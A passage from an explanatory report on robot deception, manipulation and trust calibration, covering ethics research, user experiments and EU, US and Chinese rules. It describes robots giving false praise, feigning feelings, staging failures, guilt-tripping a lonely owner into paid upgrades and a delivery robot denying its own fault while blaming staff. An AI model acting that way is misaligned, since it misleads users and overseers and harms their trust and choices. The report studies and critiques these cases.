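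A robot's deception may also harm people other than the user. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) likewise judges deception by its effect on the recipient, but gives more weight to long-term effects on the trust that makes cooperation possible. A white lie from one robot might hurt nobody, but people could learn to discount what any robot tells them if thousands of robots lie this way.

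### Deception for the person's own good

Roboticists who defend some deception usually argue that it can help the person deceived. *Other-oriented Robot Deception* (Shim and Arkin, 2016) separates self-oriented deception, which benefits the deceiver, from other-oriented deception, which benefits the deceived, and argues that social robots should use only the second kind. Its examples from human life include placebos and a fake bus stop outside a German nursing home, where residents with Alzheimer's disease who want to go home can wait safely. In one robotic therapy system, the display showed patients less force than they were using, and they pushed harder.

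Shim and Arkin tested false praise on 34 people aged 58 to 95. Participants sorted pills into weekly boxes while answering ten memory questions, such as which letter came third from the end of a list. A small Nao robot reacted to their answers with happy or sad gestures. For half the participants, these reactions were always honest. For the others, the robot began to celebrate wrong answers once they had made several mistakes. It did this about twice per person.

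The deceived participants reported feeling less frustrated and less rushed, and said they had put in less effort. They answered 5.33 questions correctly on average, compared with 6.6 for those who got honest feedback. Shim and Arkin report that this difference was not significant (p = 0.5), but the averages and spreads they give imply a much smaller p-value, so the false praise may have made people less accurate. Shim and Arkin suggest that deceived participants felt less effort because they were more engaged. But participants may equally have tried less hard because they thought they were doing well, which would be a problem if they were sorting real medicine.

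The experiment illustrates the main objection, which is that the deceiver decides what counts as a benefit. The robot spared people some frustration but withheld information they might have wanted. They could not object, because the praise worked only while they believed it. Kant goes further and condemns the lie even when the benefit is real. In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), Ronald Arkin weighs Kant's view against cases in which a lie might save a life, such as calming a panicking victim during a rescue, and does not claim to settle the matter.

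The best way to answer the objection about who decides is to ask people beforehand. A therapy patient could agree to a display that sometimes understates force, without knowing when it will. The patient would then have chosen the deception, much as volunteers in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo. This doesn't work for a panicking stranger or someone with advanced dementia, so the case for deceiving them has to rest on the benefit alone.

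The participants were undecided. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that a robot may hide or misrepresent information to help people averaged 3.24, and their agreement that it should always be honest averaged 3.0. They were slightly more accepting of such deception when asked about a specific context.

### Nudging people to treat others better

Deceiving or nudging people for their own good is paternalism. Borenstein and Arkin ask whether a robot may nudge its owner for the good of someone else, which is more controversial. A robot could tap a parent on the shoulder to draw attention to a child who has watched television alone for hours. It could smile when children share their toys and look disappointed when they refuse. It could also find free time in its owner's calendar and suggest volunteering to teach adults to read.

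Borenstein and Arkin start from the premise that the world would be better if more people acted justly. They borrow their definition of justice from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are fair only if they benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged. If robots can encourage just behaviour without force, there is some reason to let them. But Borenstein and Arkin do not conclude that designers should build these robots, and they see two serious objections. Nudging a rational adult may fail to respect that person's choices, even when the motive is good. Whoever controls the nudges could also use them to sell products or win votes.

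How much weight these objections carry depends on how much control the user has. Borenstein and Arkin compare three designs:

- With opt in, the robot nudges only after the user chooses this setting.
- With opt out, the robot nudges by default until the user changes the setting.
- With no way out, the user can avoid the nudges only by not using the robot.

An opt-in design respects choice best, but it mostly reaches people who already want to give to charity or volunteer. An opt-out design reaches more people because they tend to leave default settings alone, so an unchanged setting is poor evidence that the user agrees with it. A design with no way out could be defensible for preventing serious harm, as in cars that limit speed, but it is hard to justify for encouraging generosity.

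Users can control a nudge only if they know about it. Calboli (2022) discusses transparency as a way to protect people's autonomy when robots nudge them. Another approach is to change what the robot nudges people towards. *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019) proposes nudging them towards contemplative exercises that gradually build concern for others. Someone who benefits from these exercises would then act on their own judgement, with or without the robot. This partly addresses the worry about autonomy, but somebody still has to decide which dispositions count as improvements.

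### Levels of human-likeness

A robot that feigns disappointment, for example, presents itself as more human than it is. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) grades such designs by what the machine claims about itself.

| Level | What the robot claims | Example | When it may be allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A silent vacuum cleaner | No deception to justify |
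| 1 | A human-like manner, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | The standard for most uses |
| 2 | Goals of its own, without correcting the user | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Where there is a strong reason, such as better health |
| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | "I'll be very upset if you don't" take your medication | In rare cases, such as preventing a suicide |

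The level depends on what the robot claims, not on what people imagine. A silent vacuum cleaner stays at level 0 even if its owner names it, but one that says "I love to vacuum!" is at level 3. Babel and colleagues also apply the scale to earlier experiments. They place the robot that said it would be happy if people used its jelly bean guess close to level 3, and Pepper at level 2 when it ran the memory experiment and spoke of "my study".

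The framework draws attention to wording that designers might use without thinking, but two of its assumptions are open to doubt. It treats a robot's claim to have goals as deceptive, although a robot can have goals in Danaher's thin sense. It also allows a robot to return to level 1 by adding that it can't really love anything. This disclaimer corrects the user's belief, but the user may keep responding to the robot as if it had feelings. The levels measure how much a robot pretends, so a level 1 robot could still manipulate people by other means.

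### Whether users can give informed consent

Babel and colleagues would require consent at every level, through a conversation between the robot and the user about its aims, methods, risks and the parties involved. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that information is enough. Informed consent in medicine and research requires people to understand what they are agreeing to as well as receive the facts, and social robots make that understanding difficult.

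People can't see much of what a robot can do. It may close its eyes while recording through another camera, or search a customer's social media while selling to them. People also respond socially to faces and movement almost automatically, much as filmgoers grow attached to characters they know are fictional. And a robot can influence people without being open to influence in return, so the conversation lacks the give and take that normally protects both sides.

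In the file-renaming experiment, participants knew they could leave, but many kept working for the robot. Consenting at the start did not make it easy to stop later. Contracts don't solve the problem either. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of parents who want a robot to help their autistic child and must accept the company's terms without changes or go without the robot.

They compare makers of social robots with bars. A bar profits from selling something that weakens drinkers' judgement, so the law requires it to take some care of them. A company that profits from lowering people's guard may owe its users similar care. The comparison has limits, since a friendly robot does not impair judgement as alcohol does, and most adults can enjoy fictional characters without letting them cloud decisions about money. But it supports making the company partly responsible for protecting users.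 At a minimum, users should be able to stop the robot without arguing with it, and the company should ask for consent again when the robot gains a new ability or purpose.

### How people judge robot lies

AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) reports an experiment that tested how the public responds to Danaher's three types of deception. Andres Rosero and colleagues gave each of 498 people one of three stories. In one, a care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot secretly filmed a visitor. In the third, a shop robot falsely complained of pain while moving furniture.

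Participants judged three kinds of robot deception: filming in secret, lying to spare a patient grief, and feigning pain. They rated the secret filming as the most deceptive and approved of it least. Most said that nothing could justify it, and they tended to blame the robot's developers or owners. They rated the lie and the feigned pain as about equally deceptive, but generally approved of the lie and disapproved of the feigned pain.

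These judgements support Danaher's view that hiding an ability is the worst type of deception, but not the view that pretending to have a feeling is usually harmless. However, each type appeared in only one story, with its own setting and motive. People may have disliked the filming because it invaded someone's privacy, and accepted the lie to the patient because it was kind. A better test would give every type both a kind and a selfish motive. For instance, a robot might hide its ability to detect falls to avoid worrying a patient, or lie about the weather to sell umbrellas.

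People can also enjoy being tricked. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that imitates the street vendors who keep snatching a cone away before handing it over. Their analysis covers 90 people, who each received a cone-shaped object once directly and once after a series of tricks they had not been warned about.

| Rating | Effect of the tricks |
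|---|---|
| Pleasure, engagement and challenge | Higher |
| Robot's competence | Higher, by a smaller amount |
| Robot's reliability | Lower |
| Robot's ethics, transparency and benevolence | Lower |
| Perceived safety | Lower |

The lower reliability ratings were accurate, since the robot had repeatedly failed to hand over the cone. The drop in the moral ratings is more surprising, because the routine was obviously a game. It suggests that people can have fun with a robot and still judge it less honest. The length of the tricks did not significantly affect the ratings.

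Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares technological illusions with stage magic, which performer and audience create together. The comparison fits the ice cream routine, because people can see they are being teased and the teasing soon ends. It fits less well when the audience doesn't know there is a show, a point Sharkey and Sharkey make about young children and people with cognitive impairments.

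People react differently when they discover a serious lie. In *Lying about lying* (2023), cited by Kim and colleagues, Rogers, Webber and Howard had 341 people online and 20 in person drive a friend to hospital in a simulated emergency. A robot assistant warned them of police ahead and advised them not to speed. At the end they learned there had been no police, and the robot gave one of several replies.

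None of the robot's replies after lying fully restored trust. The most effective was a plain "I'm sorry" that did not admit to lying. Among the replies that did admit it, explaining why the robot had lied worked best. People who heard only "I'm sorry" may have assumed that the robot had made a mistake. If so, they trusted it more because they still didn't know what it had done. A deployer who chose an apology by its effect on trust would then pick the one that concealed the lie.

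### Four test cases

The positions are easier to compare on particular robots. The table applies three questions to four of them.

| Robot | Would users endorse the influence if told? | Whose interest does it serve? | Does it leave them with true beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops bottles on purpose to lower trust | Its aim perhaps, but probably not its method | The user's, if the robot's model is right | About the glass, but not about the bottles |
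| Denies a fault it had | No | The maker's or deployer's | No |
| Looks cute but has poor abilities | Perhaps, if they want company more than help | The maker's, and possibly the user's | Only if they can check what it does |
| Feigns disappointment when the user skips exercise | Perhaps, if they asked for encouragement | The user's, unless someone else profits | About exercise, but perhaps not about the robot |

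The robot drops bottles so that its partner will take over the wine glass, which the robot does tend to break. By hiding how well it carries bottles, it commits the type of deception that Danaher considers gravest. But calling this betrayal seems too strong, because the trick is meant to help and clearing a table together is hardly a friendship. The trick also meets Shim and Arkin's condition, since the deceived person benefits. However, a spoken warning about the glass could achieve the same result honestly, which counts against the trick. A designer who gives a robot no honest way to ask for help is partly responsible for the deception.

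A delivery robot that took medicine to the wrong room denies fault and blames the room information. All the positions condemn this denial. It combines two of Danaher's types of deception, because it misleads the user about the world and conceals a fault in the robot. It also harms people outside the conversation, since staff take the blame and nobody repairs the fault. It harms the user too if keeping trust high leads to worse choices, as it did in the hospital simulation.

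A robot's denial can also be a mistake, if its software has misdiagnosed the failure. The denial would then not be a lie, but in Sharkey and Sharkey's view it would still be deceptive, and the maker would share the blame if the mistake was foreseeable. A robot that can't identify the cause of a failure should say so.

The disagreement over intent matters most for the cute robot. If its designers only wanted to make a pleasant machine, there is no deception by Sorell and Draper's standard, because nobody set out to create a false belief. For Sharkey and Sharkey, there is deception if buyers come to think the robot understands them or can look after a child. Danaher would tell buyers to check the robot's appearance against the rest of its behaviour. They can't do this before paying, but the maker can, and could publish the robot's success rates. A maker who withholds them to protect sales can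 no longer claim good intentions.

A user may know that a robot coach feels nothing and still exercise to avoid its disappointed face. This user holds no false belief, but the robot may still be manipulating them through guilt. If they chose this setting and can turn it off, they are using the robot to carry out their own plan, much as people ask a friend to nag them, which is not the case if their insurer switched it on. The strength of the display also matters. A brief frown is closer to a nudge, while claims of lasting hurt reach level 3 on Babel and colleagues' scale and could keep an injured person exercising.

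The question about endorsement explains the most here. Judging only by whether beliefs are true would rule out a therapy display that the patient had agreed to in advance, while considering only interests would approve the dropped bottles, even though a sentence would have worked. Asking about endorsement also shows which influences depend on secrecy. The coach's frown may still work after it is explained, as the cash machine does, but the denial stops working once the user learns the truth.

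Endorsement is an incomplete test because users who are already attached to a robot may approve of almost anything it does, and people with advanced dementia may be unable to say whether they approve. In those cases, someone independent of the maker has to judge the person's interests.

### Calibration by deceptive means

A designer can use false evidence to bring a user to the right level of trust. Calibrating trust therefore doesn't rule out deception, because calibration describes only the level of trust, not how the user reached it.

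In the earlier example, a robot succeeds at 60% of its tasks, and a new user expects 90% and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed tasks. If the robot performs at its true rate, the user still expects 70% after 20 tasks and 62% after 140. If the robot instead fails on purpose in its first five tasks, the estimate drops to 9/15, or exactly 60%. The staged failures therefore score far better than honest work on a measure that compares only trust with ability.

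The user now estimates the robot's reliability correctly, but only because they mistook five staged failures for accidents. They may avoid the particular tasks that the robot pretended to fail at. If they find out, they may also stop believing what they see, since any later failure or success could be staged. Similarly, a robot could correct trust that is too low by telling a false story about its past successes, and the user's trust would be well calibrated until they checked the story.

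Honest evidence can change a user's trust as fast as deception can. A user learns more from a record of 600 successes in the last 1,000 attempts than from five dropped objects, and the record can list each task separately. Designers are most tempted to deceive when people ignore such figures, as many did with the drone's reliability indicator. A designer can instead make the truth harder to miss, for example with a written warning like the drone's. Even a staged failure can be honest if the user knows it is a demonstration, as in the training session described earlier.

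## Laws and standards on manipulative robots

Making a robot that gains trust dishonestly may be wrong without being illegal. The most specific ban is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025 and prohibits some manipulative AI systems, in robots as well as in software. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

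The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the bans on manipulation and exploitation unchanged. It also banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

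### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Two of the bans in Article 5 matter for robots that influence people. Both cover selling an AI system, putting it into service and using it, so they bind makers and deployers.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Means | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Use of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
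| Distortion | It aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | It aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so |
| Harm | Significant harm to the person, someone else or a group, either actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to the person or someone else, either actual or reasonably likely |

A system breaks the law only if every element in a column is present and each leads to the next. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets these elements. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

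Subliminal techniques use sights, sounds or touches too brief or faint to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, often by exploiting a bias or a personal weakness, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. A technique can count even if people know about it, as long as they can't resist it. It can also count if nobody intended it, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines cover systems that learn to manipulate or deceive during training. A planner that comes up with false advice by itself, like the one in the protective gear simulation, could therefore meet the first element. Incidental manipulation does not count if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

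Authorities normally judge distortion by asking how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. They may consider a particular person instead when the manipulation is personalised, as it could be with a robot that uses generative AI and stores its owner's earlier conversations.

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity and duration matter, as do the number and vulnerability of the people affected. Two of the Commission's examples involve physical products. One is a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. The other is a robot for older people that forces them to do things against their will and seriously worsens their mental health. The Commission says that assistive robots in general are not affected.

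Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. It can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it has to be open about its aims, give accurate information and leave people able to decide for themselves. A language course may also use subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely consent, just as the therapy patient in the previous section agrees to a misleading display.

### A home robot that sells upgrades

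Suppose a companion robot detects that its lonely 45-year-old owner is sad, and tells him it will miss their evening talks unless he buys an upgrade for €10 a month. The ban on exploitation probably doesn't protect him. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude loneliness from the vulnerabilities the ban covers, because anyone can be lonely. An 85-year-old owner might have a claim if the robot took advantage of age-related cognitive decline.

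The ban on manipulation is more promising, because the robot makes a false claim about its feelings and times it for when he is least able to resist. The Commission gives a similar example, in which a system secretly reads customers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are likely to pay.

The company's records could help establish distortion. If 4% of owners buy after a neutral offer and 12% of similar owners buy after the sad one, about two thirds of the buyers in the second group would probably not have bought after the neutral one.

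The case is likely to fail because the harm to each person is too small. Losing €120 a year is not a significant harm for most people, though losing all their savings or becoming so emotionally dependent that they harm themselves would be. The Commission counts the number of victims when it weighs harm, but it also says that the effect on each individual must be significant. A company could therefore probably take €120 a year from each of 100,000 owners, or €12 million in total, without breaking this ban.

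### A care robot that presses a patient to take medicine

A care robot uses persuasion when it reminds a patient to take a pill and truthfully explains what the pill is for. Suppose instead that an 80-year-old with mild dementia refuses a pill. The robot asks eight more times and falsely says that the nurse will lose her job if the patient doesn't take it, and the patient gives in.

Both bans could apply, but the one on exploitation fits better because the robot uses a weakness due to disability. It also requires less proof, since nobody has to show that the robot impaired the patient's ability to make an informed decision.

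The requirement of significant harm may again not be met if the robot pressures the patient to take the right pill and the pill does the patient good. The Commission's 2025 guidelines similarly treat a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the long-term benefit outweighs temporary discomfort. The answer would change if the robot mistakenly pressed the patient to take a second dose, or if repeated pressure caused lasting distress.

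The Act also allows such techniques in lawful medical treatment if the patient or a legal representative has explicitly consented. Pressuring a patient who has refused hardly meets that condition. But a robot that falls outside the exception is not illegal for that reason alone, because the authorities still have to establish significant harm.

The same threshold leaves most of the experiments described earlier outside the bans. For example, Pepper's false claim to share people's exercise preferences only led them to do some extra wrist turns.

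### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. This duty applies whether or not the system could cause harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots and robotic companion pets among the systems covered. The duty does not cover industrial robots that work in closed areas without interacting with people.

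Providers need not tell people what is already obvious, but the Commission would limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A robot's nature is more obvious if it has visible mechanical parts and less obvious if it closely resembles a living thing, so a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal does not qualify. Providers also can't rely on the exception if the robot may meet children, people with cognitive impairments or others for whom its nature is less obvious.

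One clear notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions or a special tone by itself is not. The Commission's 2026 guidelines call for periodic reminders in riskier situations, such as health advice or companionship that may lead to emotional dependence. The robot also has to disclose its nature when someone asks or seems confused. AI agents that carry out tasks such as making purchases should say whom they are acting for, which would help a user who has overlooked the company behind a friendly robot.

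The Commission says that telling people a robot is an AI should help them avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. However, people learn little from this about how well the robot works, so the notice does not help a user who already knows the robot is an AI but expects too much of it.

The duty also requires providers to disclose only an AI, not a human operator, so a company could sell a remotely operated robot as autonomous without breaching Article 50(1). Consumer law is better suited to dealing with that deception.

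### Consumer protection in Europe and the United States

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines note that the directive has no threshold of significant harm. An authority need only show that a practice is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision about a transaction they would not otherwise have made. Presenting accurate information in a misleading way can also breach the directive.

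This makes the directive a better remedy for the man with the companion robot, since €10 a month is enough for it to apply. It helps the patient less, because taking a prescribed pill in a care home is not usually a commercial transaction. The patient would have to rely on national rules about medical consent. Influence can therefore fall outside both laws when nobody is selling anything and the harm is real but not significant. For example, a robot might use guilt to make residents attend a singing class.

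Woodrow Hartzog argued in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015) that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could regulate consumer robots with powers it already had. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Hartzog applied these tests to robots that exaggerate their abilities, spy on their owners or exploit people's attachment to them.

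The American test for unfairness also requires harm, but under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can count as substantial. The 100,000 owners who each lost €120 would have a stronger case under that rule than under Article 5.

Enforcement has only touched on Hartzog's concerns. In September 2025, the FTC brought a privacy case against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, over the collection of children's location data without their parents' consent. That month it also ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots, without finding that any of them had broken the law. Neither action establishes that it is unfair for a robot to use its owner's affection to sell things.

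### Machinery rules

The EU's new Machinery Regulation was not yet generally in force in December 2026. According to IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machinery safety, the regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, and an older directive applies until then.

The Regulation is mainly about physical safety, but some requirements cover how machines interact with people. Makers must take account of the psychological stress of interacting with a machine. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must also respond to people appropriately, in words or gestures, and tell operators what it is going to do and why. These explanations come closer to calibrating trust than a notice that the machine is an AI, because operators can compare what the machine announces with what it does.

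The July amendment may have left a gap in the law for such machines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act will apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Because that list omits Articles 5 and 50, a literal reading could exempt from them a single AI system that both controls a robot's arms and persuades its owner to buy upgrades. A separate sales program would still be covered, because it has no safety function and so would not be high-risk on that ground.

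Lawmakers probably did not intend this result. They presented the change as a way to avoid overlapping safety rules, and the Commission counts humanoid robots among the systems covered by the disclosure duty. The rules that classify AI in products as high-risk do not apply until 2 August 2028, so the question may not arise before then.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued them in April, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The IAPP's *China's new AI rules* links such rules to concerns about emotional dependence and manipulation, particularly among minors and older adults.

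The measures probably reach some robots. According to AI Spectrum India's *China releases draft rules for AI-powered human-like interaction services*, the December 2025 draft applied to products as well as services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally through text, images, audio or video. That description fits a talking companion robot but not a delivery robot that only beeps. The draft left out systems that companies use internally, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, so a robot supervisor in a factory would probably have been exempt.

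### Principles and technical standards

In 2010, well before the AI Act, two British public funding bodies, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), brought together experts who wrote five principles of robotics. Under the fourth, designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The principle has no harm threshold and does not limit vulnerability to age, disability or poverty, so the robot that sells upgrades to a lonely man would violate it. But the principle is only advice, so nobody can fine a company for ignoring it.

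IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, a low grade requires little more than documentation, while higher grades require the robot to explain why it did something or what it would do in a given situation. The standard is voluntary, but a hospital could require a certain grade when buying a robot. The grade doesn't measure whether users understand the robot's explanations.

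In 2017, IEEE approved P7008, a project on ethical nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. The P marks it as a project rather than a finished standard, so it places no obligations on anyone.

### Whether any rule requires calibrated trust

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | What it asks of a robot's influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Binding | No manipulation or exploitation that is likely to cause significant harm |
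| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Binding | People know that they are dealing with an AI |
| EU and US consumer law | Binding | No unfair or deceptive commercial practices |
| Chinese measures | Binding | Safeguards for human-like, emotional interaction |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Autonomous machines communicate their planned actions |
| EPSRC principles | Advisory | No deception that exploits vulnerable users |
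| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Explanations suited to each group |
| IEEE P7008 | Project | Ethical nudging |

None of these rules requires a maker to show that users' trust matches what the robot can do. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems come closest. Providers will have to state a system's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that the people who oversee it can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A provider could comply without asking users how often they expect the system to succeed. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

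For robots that count as machinery, the European Parliament and Council have told the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The Commission could include a requirement that companies test whether users accurately estimate a robot's success rate. The drone experiment, in which an accurate display barely changed what people did, suggests that such a test would be worthwhile.
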